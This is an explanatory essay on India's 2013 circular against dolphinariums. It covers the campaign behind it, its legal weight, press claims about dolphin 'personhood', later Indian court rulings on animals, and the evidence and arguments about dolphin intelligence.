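# India's 2013 dolphinarium ban and its use as a precedent for AI personhood

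## How India came to ban dolphin shows

On 17 May 2013 India's Central Zoo Authority, the statutory body that must approve and recognise every zoo in the country, told the state governments that India would not allow any dolphinarium. A dolphinarium keeps cetaceans (whales, dolphins and porpoises) for display, shows or contact with visitors. The Authority wrote on behalf of the national environment ministry, and its two-page circular, the Ministry of Environment and Forests' *Policy on establishment of dolphinarium* (2013), ended plans for several such parks before any had opened. In one paragraph the officials noted that scientists had suggested people should see dolphins as "non-human persons" with "their own specific rights". People who argue about the status of AI systems came to mention the ban because that paragraph makes it look like a case of a government extending personhood beyond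 human beings.

### Two meanings of "person"

Much of the confusion about the Indian ban comes from mixing up two uses of the word "person". A legal person is an entity that the law treats as able to hold rights or duties. A company, for example, can own a warehouse, sign a lease, sue a supplier and owe tax because a statute gives it those powers. Winding up a company may hurt its staff and shareholders, but the company itself does not feel anything.

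Philosophers call a being a moral person if it has capacities, such as self-awareness, that on this view give it a strong claim to respect. A dolphin may be one, depending on the facts about dolphin minds and on which capacities matter. A ministry cannot settle either question by decree. Even if a dolphin is a moral person, it cannot own anything or sue unless a legislature or a court gives it those powers. A law can punish people who capture dolphins without giving dolphins rights, just as a law can punish people who damage an ancient monument without giving the monument rights.

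An adult human is a person in both the moral and the legal sense, so ordinary speech seldom needs to separate the two. The phrase "non-human person" is usually meant in the moral sense and has no fixed legal meaning, but reporters did not always keep to the moral sense. *Dolphin protection* (Coelho, 2013), an article for the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle, began by stating that India had officially recognised dolphins as non-human persons. The website Ecozoic Times reposted the article under the headline *Dolphins granted legal personhood in India*, which introduced a legal term that Coelho had not used.

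### Dolphin City and the plans that followed

India had tried dolphin shows once before. In the late 1990s, Dolphin City, a marine park in Chennai, imported four dolphins from Bulgaria and staged three shows a day. All four dolphins died within six months of arriving, and the Central Zoo Authority then refused the park the recognition it needed to stay open. This account comes from *Recommendations Against Dolphinaria in India* (2013), a dossier by the Federation of Indian Animal Protection Organisations (FIAPO), which led the later campaign. Animal People's *Dolphins in India* (2013) dates the import to 1998.

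India had no dolphin shows for more than a decade afterwards, though interest in them persisted. In 2009 the mayor of Mumbai, Shubha Raul, suggested an underground aquarium and dolphin park at the city's racecourse. The small entertainment company behind the proposal admitted to the Hindustan Times that it had no experience with such projects.

More serious plans appeared in 2011 and 2012. The largest was for Sindhudurg, a coastal district of Maharashtra just north of Goa. In October 2011 the state's chief minister, Prithviraj Chavan, approved in principle a park called Sea World, modelled on SeaWorld in Orlando. It was to have a dolphin stadium, an underwater studio, theme restaurants and a golf course, at a budgeted cost of Rs 510 crore (5.1 billion rupees, or about $100 million at the time). Deccan Herald's *Govt spikes dolphinarium plans* later put the cost at Rs 1,000 crore (10 billion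 rupees), without explaining the difference.

Kerala had two plans, both in Kochi. The Greater Cochin Development Authority, a local public body, wanted a dolphin park on the waterfront for about Rs 20 crore, or some $4 million. A company called Initor Projects offered to supply wild-caught, captive-bred or rented dolphins at $155,000 to $295,000 each, and proposed three shows a day. By October 2012 the development authority was also talking to a Singapore operator, which sent experts to test the salinity of the seawater. The other plan was an oceanarium at Puthuvypeen, under the state's fisheries management society. The Hindu put its cost at Rs 480 crore. It is less clear whether this one would have held dolphins. FIAPO opposed it, but FIAPO's list of its components includes a shark tank, a lagoon and a polar pavilion, and no dolphin pool.

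In Greater Noida, outside Delhi, a property group and a Singapore leisure company were building a $9 million aquarium inside a Venice-themed resort. The developer promised sharks, penguins, walruses, octopuses and dolphins. The site was far from the sea, so the operators would have had to keep the water salty artificially.

Published lists of the affected plans differ. FIAPO's dossier, which relies on press reports from 2011 and 2012, covers six: two in Kochi, one in Sindhudurg, two in Mumbai and one in Greater Noida. The Press Trust of India, a news agency, counted four in a report that Business Standard ran as *Centre bans setting up of dolphinariums*. It left out Mumbai and Greater Noida and added Surat, in Gujarat. FIAPO knew about Surat by then, as its campaign manager, Puja Mitra, told Deccan Herald that the city's municipal corporation already had a dolphin park and shark tank under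 construction. The lists probably differ because they mix projects at very different stages, from a mayor's idea for a racecourse to a building site.

### The campaign for a national ban

The environment ministry objected to the Sindhudurg park in December 2011, well before it wrote anything about personhood. After petitions from activists, it asked the Maharashtra government "not to entertain" the proposal. According to newspaper reports reprinted by FIAPO, the ministry held that the Wild Life (Protection) Act, 1972, which forbids the capture of wild animals, also ruled out the kind of commercial partnership the state wanted. The Central Zoo Authority had advised that the park would break the 2009 zoo rules, because it would not serve conservation and would make the animals perform. It added that dolphins in earlier ventures had died because their keepers were ill-prepared. None of these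 reports mentions intelligence or personhood among the reasons.

Maharashtra persisted with the project. Its tourism minister, Chhagan Bhujbal, complained that every project in the state met opposition, and the state asked the Pune institute that had done its feasibility study to prepare a fuller report in reply. One official told The Hindu that the park would not take dolphins out of their natural habitat, because the region already had dolphins.

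The letter concerned only one park, and FIAPO wanted a rule for the whole country. Writing as the federation's director in *The End of Dolphinariums in India*, Mehrotra dates its "Ban Captive Dolphins" campaign to the start of 2012. Its partners included the Wildlife Rescue and Rehabilitation Centre in Bangalore, the Born Free Foundation in Britain and the Dolphin Project of the American Earth Island Institute. The Dolphin Project's director, Ric O'Barry, was well known from *The Cove*, a documentary about the dolphin hunt at Taiji in Japan. Humane Society International and the Indian branch of People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals (PETA) also lobbied against the parks.

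The campaigners lobbied two regulators, the Animal Welfare Board of India and the Central Zoo Authority. The Board registers performing animals, and promoters must obtain this registration before training starts. According to Humane Society International's *Victory for Dolphins* (2013), the groups gave the Board evidence of stressful captures, barren concrete tanks, high mortality and injuries to people who swam with captive dolphins. In January 2013 the Board told the states to deny permits to anyone who wanted to import or capture cetaceans for entertainment, exhibition or contact with the public. Dolphin Project's *No Dolphinariums in India* reports that the Board also decided not to register any performing dolphins in future. According to FIAPO, the Zoo Authority answered the federation's petition by stating that dolphin parks counted as zoos and would need the Supreme Court's permission.

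By early 2013, a promoter who followed the rules had little prospect of opening a dolphin show. It was unclear whether the rules would be enforced, and Animal People expected developers in Mumbai, Delhi and Kerala to test that.

FIAPO set out its full case in the dossier, which it wrote with three of its partners as a guide for officials. The dossier called for a complete ban on dolphinariums and on the import, export or capture of cetaceans for performance or display. In places it extended this demand to all captive marine mammals, which would include seals.

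Most of the argument concerns the dolphins' welfare. The authors cite four studies that put the yearly death rate of captive bottlenose dolphins at between 5.6 and 7.4 per cent, compared with 3.9 per cent in the wild, though they concede that some research finds no difference. They say that captive dolphins must perform for their food and that tanks cannot replace home ranges of more than 100 kilometres. They also report that visitors to petting pools fed the dolphins french fries and put coins in their mouths.

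In the dossier, FIAPO mentions dolphins' intelligence mainly to explain why captivity is so hard on them. In one passage, drawing on earlier campaign literature, it compares a dolphin's understanding to that of a two-year-old child, based on mirror experiments, and remarks that nobody would accept locking small children in a room around the clock. This comes close to an argument from personhood, but the body of the dossier never uses the phrase "non-human persons".

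### Where the phrase came from

Mitra nevertheless told Coelho that the campaign's scientific evidence had "introduced the concept of non-human persons". Other campaign papers partly bear this out. The dossier's press appendix includes a PETA India release of 24 May 2012 about a meeting with Maharashtra's chief minister. The release said that experts at the annual meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science had argued for treating dolphins as nonhuman "persons" with rights to life and liberty. PETA India's *Central Government Warns Cochin Again* (2013), dated the same day as the circular, cites scientists who had studied dolphins' high intelligence and in 2010 recommended treating them as "nonhuman persons".

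The circular's paragraph follows a similar sequence, citing unnamed scientists, then high intelligence, then the status of a non-human person. The ministry probably took the phrase from animal protection groups. It is unknown which paper its officials used. They cited no scientist or publication, and Mitra may have been thinking of submissions other than the dossier. The idea was older than the campaign, and Coelho traces it to a declaration of cetacean rights that scientists and ethicists drafted in Helsinki in 2010.

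The phrase probably came from campaigners, which may limit what it can prove. Officials may have included it in their list of reasons without considering what it would mean in law, and nothing in the history of the campaign suggests that anyone asked them to consider this. In its dossier, FIAPO asked for a ban on facilities and trade, but not for standing to sue on a dolphin's behalf or any other change in the animals' legal status.

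### May 2013

Jayanthi Natarajan, the minister for environment and forests, announced the decision before the circular was issued, telling the Hindustan Times on 8 May, "We will not allow dolphinariums." Animal People's *India bans dolphin exhibitions* (2013) quotes the newspaper's explanation that the Prevention of Cruelty to Animals Act, 1960 and the Wild Life (Protection) Act prohibit the display of animals for amusement. This explanation, too, relied on existing law and did not mention personhood. The same day, PETA credited its own lobbying in a statement that ran in Business Standard's *Dolphinarium plans disallowed, PETA claims credit*.

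Other campaigners welcomed the minister's remark but wanted something firmer. Humane Society International stressed that legislation still had to follow. In a statement that Business Standard carried the next day, FIAPO hoped the minister would "actively legislate a complete prohibition". A circular followed on 17 May instead of legislation.

They still greeted it as a triumph, and much of their delight was about the wording. Mitra told Down To Earth, an Indian environmental magazine, that the language on cetacean rights was "phenomenal". Business Standard's *Conservationists hail decision to ban dolphineriums* (2013) carried a statement of 18 May in which Mitra thanked Natarajan for recognising that "dolphins and indeed all cetaceans be seen as non-human persons". The officials had only reported a suggestion by scientists about dolphins, but within a day the leading campaign group was presenting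 it as the minister's own view and extending it to all whales and porpoises.

The first practical effect was in Kochi, where the development authority had still been pursuing plans for a dolphin park. The former environment minister Maneka Gandhi had already attacked the park in The Hindu as a "colossal waste of money". She estimated that India would need to spend at least Rs 50 crore, two and a half times the park's budget, on a breeding programme to replace the dolphins that died. On 16 May, at PETA India's urging, the chair of the Animal Welfare Board, R. M. Kharb, wrote to the development authority's chairman, N. Venugopal, warning that the project would violate the Prevention of Cruelty to Animals Act.

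After the circular, Venugopal gave up on the dolphin park. The development authority told Coelho that it had withdrawn the park's licences. "It is illegal now," Venugopal said. "It is over." The chairman gave The Hindu a milder account, saying that the ministry had written asking the authority to desist and the authority had promised not to proceed. In Kochi there seems to have been little more than a site and a proposal, although Coelho described dolphin parks as under construction across the country. The authority soon planned an Rs 18 crore aquarium for the land, with an underwater restaurant and more than a thousand species of marine fish.

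## What the circular says and what force it has in law

B. S. Bonal, the Central Zoo Authority's member secretary, signed the circular and addressed it to the chief secretary, environment department and chief wildlife warden of every state. It opens with a complaint that state bodies kept planning dolphin parks to attract tourists. Seven paragraphs beginning "Whereas" follow. Lawyers call these recitals, and they give reasons for a decision but do not order anything. The decision is in the operative part, which here is the final paragraph, beginning "Therefore". The sentence about non-human persons is in the sixth recital.

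### The recitals

The officials classified dolphinariums as zoos because section 2(39) of the Wild Life (Protection) Act defined a zoo as an establishment that kept captive animals for exhibition to the public. Most of the ban's legal force comes from this classification, since under section 38H nobody may establish a zoo without the Central Zoo Authority's prior approval or operate one without its recognition. The Ministry of Environment and Forests added that a new zoo also needed the Supreme Court's approval, under an order of 20 November 2000 in *Navin M. Raheja v. Union of India*.

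The ministry then overstated the test for recognition by writing that the Authority could recognise a zoo only if satisfied that this was in the interest of protecting and conserving wildlife. India Code's *The Wild Life (Protection) Act, 1972* (1972) requires the Authority to consider those interests but does not make them decisive. The Authority must have "due regard" to them and to the official standards, and must then be satisfied that it should recognise the zoo.

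The officials noted in two recitals that the Act's schedules of protected animals covered all cetaceans and that India had made the Gangetic dolphin its national aquatic animal.

In the recital on personhood, the ministry itself stated that cetaceans are "highly intelligent and sensitive". It then reported that "various scientists who have researched dolphin behavior have suggested" that people should see dolphins as non-human persons, which "should have their own specific rights". The sentence ends by calling it morally unacceptable to keep dolphins captive for entertainment, but the grammar leaves it unclear whether this is the scientists' view or the ministry's. The officials did not list any rights or name anyone who could enforce them, and the words "should have" imply that dolphins did not yet have these rights.

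In the last recital, the ministry wrote that cetaceans do not survive well in captivity and that confinement alters their behaviour and causes "extreme distress".

### The decision

In the circular's operative part, the ministry announced that it had "decided not to allow" dolphinariums in the country. State governments "are advised to reject" any proposal that involves importing or capturing cetaceans for commercial entertainment, exhibition or interaction with visitors. The word "person" there refers to people who might propose a dolphin park.

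The ban would stand without the personhood recital, and its operative part would read the same. The officials could still have relied on the law that makes a dolphinarium a zoo, the Authority's power to refuse approval, and the harm that captivity does to cetaceans. The recital gives a moral reason for a ban but no power to impose one. It may still have influenced the officials, who wrote that they had decided "in view of the foregoing", and it may help to explain why they refused dolphin shows altogether instead of setting standards for the tanks.

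### Advice or command

An Indian ministry can use a circular to instruct its own staff or to announce how it will use powers it already has. It generally needs the authority of an Act, or of rules made under one, to impose duties on outsiders, and a circular cannot override either. The operative part of the dolphinarium circular cites no power to give orders to the states. The officials "advised" the states, which was probably all they could do under the Act.

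The Zoo Authority's own powers are narrow. Under section 38C it sets minimum standards for housing and veterinary care, assesses zoos, recognises or derecognises them, and coordinates breeding, training and research. It may also perform "such other functions as may be necessary" for the Act's purposes regarding zoos, but such a general clause is a weak basis for commanding a state government to follow a nationwide ban. When Parliament wanted an authority to issue commands, it said so explicitly. Section 38-O lets the National Tiger Conservation Authority issue written directions to "any person, officer or authority", who "shall be bound to comply". The chapter on the Zoo Authority has no such provision.

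The central government had no general power under the Act to direct the states until 1 April 2023, when section 62B took effect. *The Wild Life (Protection) Amendment Act, 2022* (Gazette of India, 2022) added that section, and the ministry could now use it to reissue the ban as a direction to the states. In 2013 the ministry could instead have made a formal rule under section 63, which covers the standards for recognising zoos. It would have had to publish the rule and lay it before both houses of Parliament, which could have changed or annulled it. The circular avoided that scrutiny but had less legal force.

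This weakness matters less in practice because a state that ignored the advice would still need the Zoo Authority's approval under section 38H to open a dolphinarium. Promoters could expect a refusal based on the circular.

### Other legal barriers

The Act also restricted how a promoter could obtain dolphins. Section 9 prohibits hunting, which is defined to include capturing and trapping, so nobody could simply take dolphins from Indian waters. Section 40 restricts the possession of certain protected species. Under section 38-I, a zoo may acquire animals only from another recognised zoo. Read literally, that would rule out a dealer like the one that offered dolphins to Kochi.

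Separate rules governed imports. According to FIAPO's dossier, India's trade policy prohibited importing wild animals covered by the Act. To get an exception, zoos and circuses needed a chief wildlife warden's recommendation and a licence from the Director General of Foreign Trade, and they had to comply with CITES, the treaty on international trade in endangered species. Customs officers could treat a breach as an offence. The Animal Welfare Board's decision not to register performing dolphins also restricted shows. It did not cover parks that only displayed dolphins, so the Zoo Authority's approval mattered more for them.

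The circular and the dossier differ on how strictly the law protected dolphins in 2013. According to the ministry, Schedule I, the list with the strongest protection, named the Gangetic and snubfin dolphins, while Part I of Schedule II covered cetaceans in general. FIAPO wrote that Schedule I covered all cetaceans. *Schedule Species (Mammals)*, a list based on the old schedules, supports FIAPO because it places the common bottlenose dolphin and 28 other cetaceans in Schedule I.

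The disagreement did not affect the hunting ban, which then applied to Schedules I to IV, but it did matter for possession. Section 40 covered Schedule I and Part II of Schedule II, so it would have applied to the common bottlenose dolphin, the usual show species, on FIAPO's account but not on the ministry's.

The 2022 amendment replaced the schedules. Schedule I now names twelve dolphins, the finless porpoise and seventeen whales, including the killer whale. Schedule II covers every other cetacean. The Indo-Pacific bottlenose dolphin is in Schedule I, but the common bottlenose dolphin falls into Schedule II. The hunting ban protects both species. Parliament also limited two provisions to Schedule I animals: section 40 and the rule that a zoo needs the Authority's permission to acquire an animal. If FIAPO described the old law correctly, the common bottlenose dolphin has lost some protection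 since the circular. It still counts as a "captive animal" when someone keeps it in a tank, and the new definition of a zoo still includes places that exhibit captive animals, so a dolphinarium still needs the Authority's approval.

### A developer and a lawyer

If a company applied today to build a stadium for four imported common bottlenose dolphins, the state government would probably reject the plan on the ministry's advice. If the state favored the plan, the company would still need approval from the Zoo Authority, which would probably refuse.

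The company would have an arguable complaint. Parliament gave the power of approval to the Authority, but the circular records a decision by the ministry. The company could argue that the Authority must judge the application on its merits and not simply apply a blanket policy. The Act also entitles an applicant for recognition to a hearing before any refusal and to an appeal within thirty days, but the appeal goes to the central government, which made the policy. If the company then persuaded a court that the Authority had applied the policy without being willing to consider an exception, the court would probably order a fresh decision, and the Authority could refuse again on conservation or welfare grounds.

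Import law might be easier to satisfy. The amended Act bars imports for "primarily commercial purposes" only for species in Appendix I of CITES. The common bottlenose dolphin is in Appendix II, for which the Act requires a permit or certificate from the exporting country. The company would still need to comply with trade policy and, for a show, register the animals with the Animal Welfare Board. If it opened without the Zoo Authority's recognition, prosecutors would charge it under the Act, since the circular creates no offence.

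Suppose a hotel keeps a dolphin in a pool, and a lawyer sues in the dolphin's name, relying only on the circular. The judge would first ask what law allows a dolphin to bring a case. The lawyer could point only to a recital in which officials reported a suggestion by scientists. The circular lists no rights to enforce and gives nobody the job of representing the dolphin. The case would almost certainly fail at this stage.

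The Act weighs against treating a dolphin as a person. Its definition of "person" includes companies and associations. The definition is open-ended, but Parliament did not add animals when it rewrote it in 2022. Under section 39, a wild animal kept in breach of the Act becomes the property of the state government. The lawyer would do better to sue on behalf of an animal protection group instead of the dolphin, and ask the court to enforce the rules on zoos, hunting and cruelty. That case could free the dolphin without any finding that it is a person.

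### How the press read it

Coelho opened the Deutsche Welle article by announcing that India had recognized dolphins as non-human persons and that people must respect their rights to life and liberty. The circular mentions neither life nor liberty. Both words appear in the 2010 Helsinki declaration on cetacean rights, which Coelho quoted later in the article, and the opening line seems to combine the two documents. Coelho also presented the "non-human persons" passage as the government's own statement, omitting that the ministry had attributed it to scientists. Coelho described the order itself accurately, writing that the ministry had "advised" the states.

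A few months later the story circulated again, and the technology site Gizmodo published a correction titled *No, India did not just grant dolphins the status of humans*. It quoted the recital in full and correctly explained that being seen as a non-human person is different from having a person's legal rights. But it also claimed that the Indian government had said dolphins "should" be recognised as legal persons. The ministry had reported this "should" as the scientists' suggestion, and Gizmodo added the word "legal".

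The Eco Jurisprudence Monitor, an academic database of laws and court cases about nature, repeats part of the mistake. Kauffman, Haas and colleagues (2026) state in *India Ministry of Environment & Forests Policy* that the ministry "declared" that dolphins should be seen as non-human persons. They correctly classify the document as a policy and file it under "Personhood", among other headings. That heading seems to mark only the subject, because the database also files a failed Romanian bill under it, but a reader could take it to mean that India conferred personhood.

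In 2014 Remus Cernea, a member of the Romanian parliament, tried to confer the status by law, introducing a bill that declared dolphins to be non-human persons. According to *Romania Law* (Kauffman, Haas and colleagues, 2025), the bill would have given every dolphin in Romania a right to life, to bodily integrity and to free movement in its natural environment. It would have allowed people to capture or hold a dolphin only to give it medical help or protect it from imminent danger, and would have banned separating it from its family or group. The upper house voted against the bill.

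Cernea asked a legislature to make dolphins persons with specific rights, and it refused. India's officials achieved more for dolphins by regulating zoos. They stopped the dolphin parks without asking Parliament for anything or creating any rights.

### What Indian courts later held about animals

Indian judges considered the legal status of animals after 2013, in cases about bulls, horses and cows. In *Animal Welfare Board of India v. A. Nagaraja* (2014), the Supreme Court held that jallikattu, a sport in which crowds try to subdue a bull, violated the Prevention of Cruelty to Animals Act. The court also interpreted the constitutional right to life broadly enough to include animal life, and wrote that animals have a right to live with "honour and dignity". According to Ahmad, a foreign law specialist at the Law Library of Congress, the court did not explicitly make animals legal persons.

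Bharti, a law professor in Delhi, argues in *Jallikattu Tug of War, and Indian Supreme Court's Tango* that it did so by implication. The argument relies on the American jurist Wesley Hohfeld, who held that one party's duty implies another party's right. If the cruelty law obliges a keeper to treat a bull well, the bull has a right to that treatment, and whatever holds rights is a legal person. Bharti also cites the English jurist John Austin, who thought that some duties, including duties towards animals, have no matching right. If Austin was correct, the keeper's duty does not show that the bull has a right.

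In 2018, the petitioner in a case about overloaded horse carts asked the Uttarakhand High Court to make the whole animal kingdom a legal person, and two judges agreed. *Uttarakhand (India) High Court Case* (Kauffman, Haas and colleagues, 2026) quotes their declaration that "the entire animal kingdom including avian and aquatic" consists of legal entities with the rights, duties and liabilities of a living person. The judges also declared every citizen of the state to be in the position of a parent towards animals. The personhood declaration is far stronger than anything in the circular, and its wording covers dolphins.

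One of those judges, Rajiv Sharma, repeated the declaration in 2019 at the Punjab and Haryana High Court, in an appeal by people convicted of illegally taking cows out of Haryana. JURIST's *India court rules in favor of legal person status for all animals* reports that Sharma upheld the convictions but imposed no prison sentence, and then issued detailed orders on animal welfare. For example, the orders limited loads on steep roads and barred people from harnessing animals to vehicles in temperatures above 99°F. A court could impose these duties on owners and officials without declaring animals legal persons.

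The Supreme Court did not follow this line. In 2020 it heard a petition to declare animals legal entities, and the judges reportedly asked how an animal could sue or be sued. They later dismissed the petition. On 18 May 2023 a Constitution Bench, the larger panel that hears major constitutional questions, allowed jallikattu to resume under amended state laws. The bench accepted that jallikattu had broken the law as it stood in 2014 but held that the amendments had fixed the problem. Ahmad describes the 2014 ruling as overturned, which is less exact.

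The bench retreated on animal rights. It found no precedent for giving animals fundamental rights, declined to engage in what it called "judicial adventurism", and doubted that anyone could use habeas corpus, the procedure for freeing a person from unlawful detention, on behalf of a stray bull. It left the legislature to decide whether to raise animals' "statutory rights" to fundamental ones. The phrase "statutory rights" suggests that the judges accepted that animals have some rights under ordinary statutes, which slightly supports Bharti's reading.

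Every Indian court must follow the Supreme Court, and both High Court declarations relied on the 2014 judgment. A lawyer could still cite the declarations, but they are now weak support for a claim that animals are persons. The circular seems to have played no part in any of these rulings. Ahmad, Bharti, JURIST, and Kauffman and colleagues trace the courts' reasoning to the constitution, the cruelty law and earlier judgments, and none of them links that reasoning to the dolphinarium policy.

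The policy has outlasted the dispute over bulls. Kauffman and colleagues list it as still in effect in 2026. The Zoo Authority has the power to refuse a dolphinarium whether or not a court regards a dolphin as a person.

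## The argument from dolphin intelligence to rights

The recital about non-human persons has no legal effect, but it contains a moral argument that can be judged on its merits. The Ministry of Environment and Forests squeezed that argument into one ungrammatical sentence. Written out in steps, it runs:

1. Dolphins are unusually intelligent compared with other animals.
2. So people should see dolphins as non-human persons.
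3. So dolphins should have their own specific rights.
4. So it is wrong to keep dolphins captive for entertainment.

Each step in the argument depends on a premise that the officials left out. They had to assume that high intelligence is enough to make an animal a person, but intelligence that is "unusually high compared with other animals" could still fall below the threshold usually set for personhood. To get from personhood to rights, they had to assume that persons have rights even if they can neither claim them nor take on duties in return. They also had to assume that these rights include a right not to be confined for other people's amusement in order to condemn dolphin shows.

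In the next recital, the ministry gave a separate argument, based on the harm of captivity, that requires no claim about dolphins' intelligence or rights. Its unstated premise is that it is wrong to cause animals extreme distress for entertainment, which even someone who thinks dolphins are no cleverer than cows can accept. The argument does depend on how dolphins fare in tanks, and FIAPO conceded that the research is mixed, at least on death rates.

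### White and the Helsinki declaration

The philosopher Thomas White, of Loyola Marymount University in Los Angeles, made the fullest case for dolphins as persons. His *Dolphin people* sets out eight criteria for personhood: a person is alive, is aware, feels positive and negative sensations, has emotions, has a sense of self, controls its own behaviour, recognises other persons and treats them appropriately, and has sophisticated cognitive abilities. White finds a strong case that dolphins meet all eight, and concludes that nobody may treat them as property.

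Many animals plausibly meet the first four criteria, so the case for dolphins in particular rests on the others. Some of the evidence for those is weak. To show that dolphins recognise other persons, White points to wild Atlantic spotted dolphins in the Bahamas, which have sought out swimmers since about 1980, for up to four hours at a time, without getting food. Curiosity would explain that just as well. White also mentions old stories of dolphins helping people in trouble at sea, but people whom dolphins pushed away from the shore were less likely to survive and report it.

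White's list requires much more than intelligence, so the ministry's version of the argument is weaker than its likely source. White (2012) used dolphins' emotional as well as cognitive sophistication to argue that they are "beyond use" by humans in *The Ethical Implications of Dolphin Intelligence*, a talk at the American Association for the Advancement of Science meeting. PETA India cited the talk in its campaign.

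White had also spoken at a conference in Helsinki in May 2010. The Helsinki Group's *Cetacean Rights* (2010) lists the psychologist Lori Marino and the organiser, Paola Cavalieri, among the other speakers. The day after the public talks, the presenters met in private and agreed on the Helsinki Group's *Declaration of Rights for Cetaceans* (2010), which affirms that all cetaceans are persons with a right to life, liberty and wellbeing. It forbids captivity, servitude, cruel treatment and removal from the wild. It also gives cetaceans freedom of movement, denies that anyone can own one, and calls for the protection of their natural environment and cultures. According to the Eco Jurisprudence Monitor, international law has not taken up the declaration.

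In *Delfines* (2013), Giménez-Candela thought that the Indian ministry's recital echoed the Helsinki group's declaration, but the resemblance is loose. The group declared every cetacean a person and opposed captivity for any purpose, while the ministry reported a suggestion about dolphins and objected to captivity for entertainment.

### What dolphins can do

The best-known evidence that dolphins have a sense of self comes from the mirror test. A researcher marks an animal where it can see the mark only in a mirror, then watches whether it uses the mirror to look at the mark. In 2001 Diana Reiss of Columbia University and Marino, then at Emory University, tested two bottlenose dolphins that were already familiar with mirrors. They marked the dolphins with black ink, pretended to mark them with a water-filled marker, or left them unmarked.

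Scientific American's *Dolphin Self-Recognition Mirrors Our Own* sets out the study's three predictions. Dolphins that recognised themselves would not treat the reflection as another dolphin, would spend longer at the mirror when marked, and would reach it faster after real or sham marking. Both dolphins behaved as predicted in all three respects.

Marino later advised FIAPO on its dossier. That link to the campaign is no reason to reject the result, but other scientists had better objections. Loth, Güntürkün and colleagues (2022), in *Through the looking glass*, explain that the controls were weak and that observers had to judge which movements counted as self-inspection. A dolphin that hurries to a mirror after someone has handled it may just want company. Morrison and Reiss (2018), in *Precocious development of self-awareness in dolphins*, reported self-recognition in two young dolphins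 that they followed for three years, but Loth and colleagues still found it unclear how Morrison and Reiss had classified the behaviour.

Their own test required much less guesswork. They marked four dolphins in German zoos with yellow dye around one eye and transparent dye around the other, then timed how long each animal turned each side to the mirror. The three males tended to swim anticlockwise, which exposed the right eye, but they showed the left eye more when it had the yellow mark. Three of the four dolphins looked in the mirror for longer when they had a visible mark. The fourth, Darwin, ignored the mirror and turned its marked eye towards the underside of the water's surface, which also reflects.

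Loth and colleagues conclude that dolphins can probably tell their own bodies from others. They caution that this may fall short of full self-awareness, because an animal might pass a mirror test by matching the movements it feels to the movements it sees.

The cleaner wrasse, a small reef fish that eats parasites off other fish, also passes versions of the mirror test. Researchers give it a mark that looks like a parasite. In *Cleaner fish recognize self in a mirror via self-face recognition like humans*, all ten fish scraped their throats on the tank floor after seeing the mark in a mirror, and none did so before. In *Rapid self-recognition ability in the cleaner fish*, Sogawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2025) marked nine fish that had never seen a mirror, and six tried to remove the mark within two hours.

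The wrasse result is a problem for arguments that base dolphin personhood on the mirror test. If passing proves self-awareness, then wrasses are self-aware, and the trait no longer sets dolphins apart from most other animals. If it doesn't, dolphins may also pass without being self-aware. Sogawa and colleagues accept that the fish are self-aware. Self-awareness seems more likely to come in degrees, but then passing the test cannot distinguish persons from other animals.

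Evidence from other cetaceans is limited. *Evidence for mirror self-recognition in beluga whales* (Mildener, Buchman and colleagues, 2026) analyses 2001 recordings of four belugas at the New York Aquarium. Two rarely approached the mirror. The other two appeared to examine themselves in it, and one of them passed one of a series of mark tests. According to the paper, wild Atlantic spotted dolphins, the species in White's Bahamas example, did not inspect themselves when researchers gave them a mirror, possibly because they have more to attend to in the wild. The ministry's claim that "cetaceans in general" are highly intelligent covers about 90 species, but researchers have tested very few of them.

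Louis Herman's experiments in Honolulu are better evidence of intelligence. *What Laboratory Research has Told Us about Dolphin Cognition* (Herman, 2010) describes two dolphins that learned artificial languages. Akeakamai's words were a trainer's gestures, and Phoenix's were computer-generated sounds. Both could follow instructions of up to five words and distinguish an instruction to take the ball to the hoop from one to take the hoop to the ball.

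Akeakamai could also press a "yes" or "no" paddle to report whether a named object was in the tank. The dolphin answered correctly more than 90% of the time with one object in the tank, and about 75% of the time with three. When a trainer asked for something impossible, such as carrying a window of the tank to a surfboard, the dolphin usually stayed where it was and stared.

These dolphins were following commands, though, not holding a conversation. Gisiner and Schusterman's *Combinatorial Relationships Learned by a Language-Trained Sea Lion* describes a sea lion with similar training, so the skill may be less special to dolphins than the word "language" implies. Other experiments are more relevant to self-awareness. According to *Cetaceans Have Complex Brains for Complex Cognition*, dolphins can repeat or avoid repeating their last action on request, and can indicate when they are unsure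 which of two sounds is higher.

FIAPO also relied on brain size. Some dolphins, including the bottlenose, have brains four to five times larger than expected for their body size, compared with about seven times for humans. Great apes rank below dolphins. Brain size is indirect evidence of intelligence at best. Herman held that a species' intellect is measured by its behaviour, not its brain structure, and cited Paul Manger as a vigorous critic of claims for dolphin intelligence. The wrasse also makes it harder to argue that self-recognition requires a large brain.

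Evidence on how cetaceans communicate is less settled. National Geographic (2015) reported that there was virtually no evidence of a dolphin language. More recent work has focused on sperm whales, which exchange patterns of clicks called codas. Torrance and Tomlinson, in *If We Could Talk to the Animals, How Should We Discuss Their Legal Rights?* (2024), a law essay written with the help of ChatGPT, cite researchers who believe that the whales learn their codas and that different groups have different dialects. Torrance and Tomlinson propose the ability to communicate as one possible ground for legal rights. Dialects are a reason to take the Helsinki article on cetacean cultures seriously, but they don't establish that whales have a language, since songbirds also have dialects and don't produce anything like sentences.

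### Ranking animals by cleverness

Bottlenose dolphins are clever by any reasonable standard and probably have some sense of their own bodies. Gary Francione, a law professor at Rutgers University, argued that sentience alone should decide how people treat them. In Abolitionist Approach's *Sentience and Personhood*, a May 2013 response to the Indian news, Francione asked why recognising oneself in a mirror should matter more morally than flying or breathing under water. Francione argued that some humans with severe mental disabilities lack such cognitive abilities, and nobody thinks this makes it acceptable to experiment on them. In Francione's view, moving dolphins and great apes into a preferred group would only create "new speciesist hierarchies".

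This does not strictly refute the ministry's argument. Intelligence could be enough for rights without being necessary, in which case a hen's limited intelligence would prove nothing about what people owe it. But the officials did rank dolphins against "other animals", and their circular left zoos free to exhibit other species. *In Defense of Dolphins*, a review of White's book in Times Higher Education, illustrated the difficulty by asking whether people should be "quite" nice to dogs, which meet some of White's criteria. The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *persons of the sea* (2010) raised a similar worry, that any list of required traits excludes those who lack them.

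Mental abilities may still matter for some questions. The philosopher Peter Singer, whom Francione quotes, thinks it is worse to kill a being with hopes for the future than to kill a chicken. On that view, a dolphin's intelligence affects how much it loses by dying. Francione rejects the idea that an interest in staying alive depends on humanlike self-awareness. Neither view would justify making dolphins suffer for a show.

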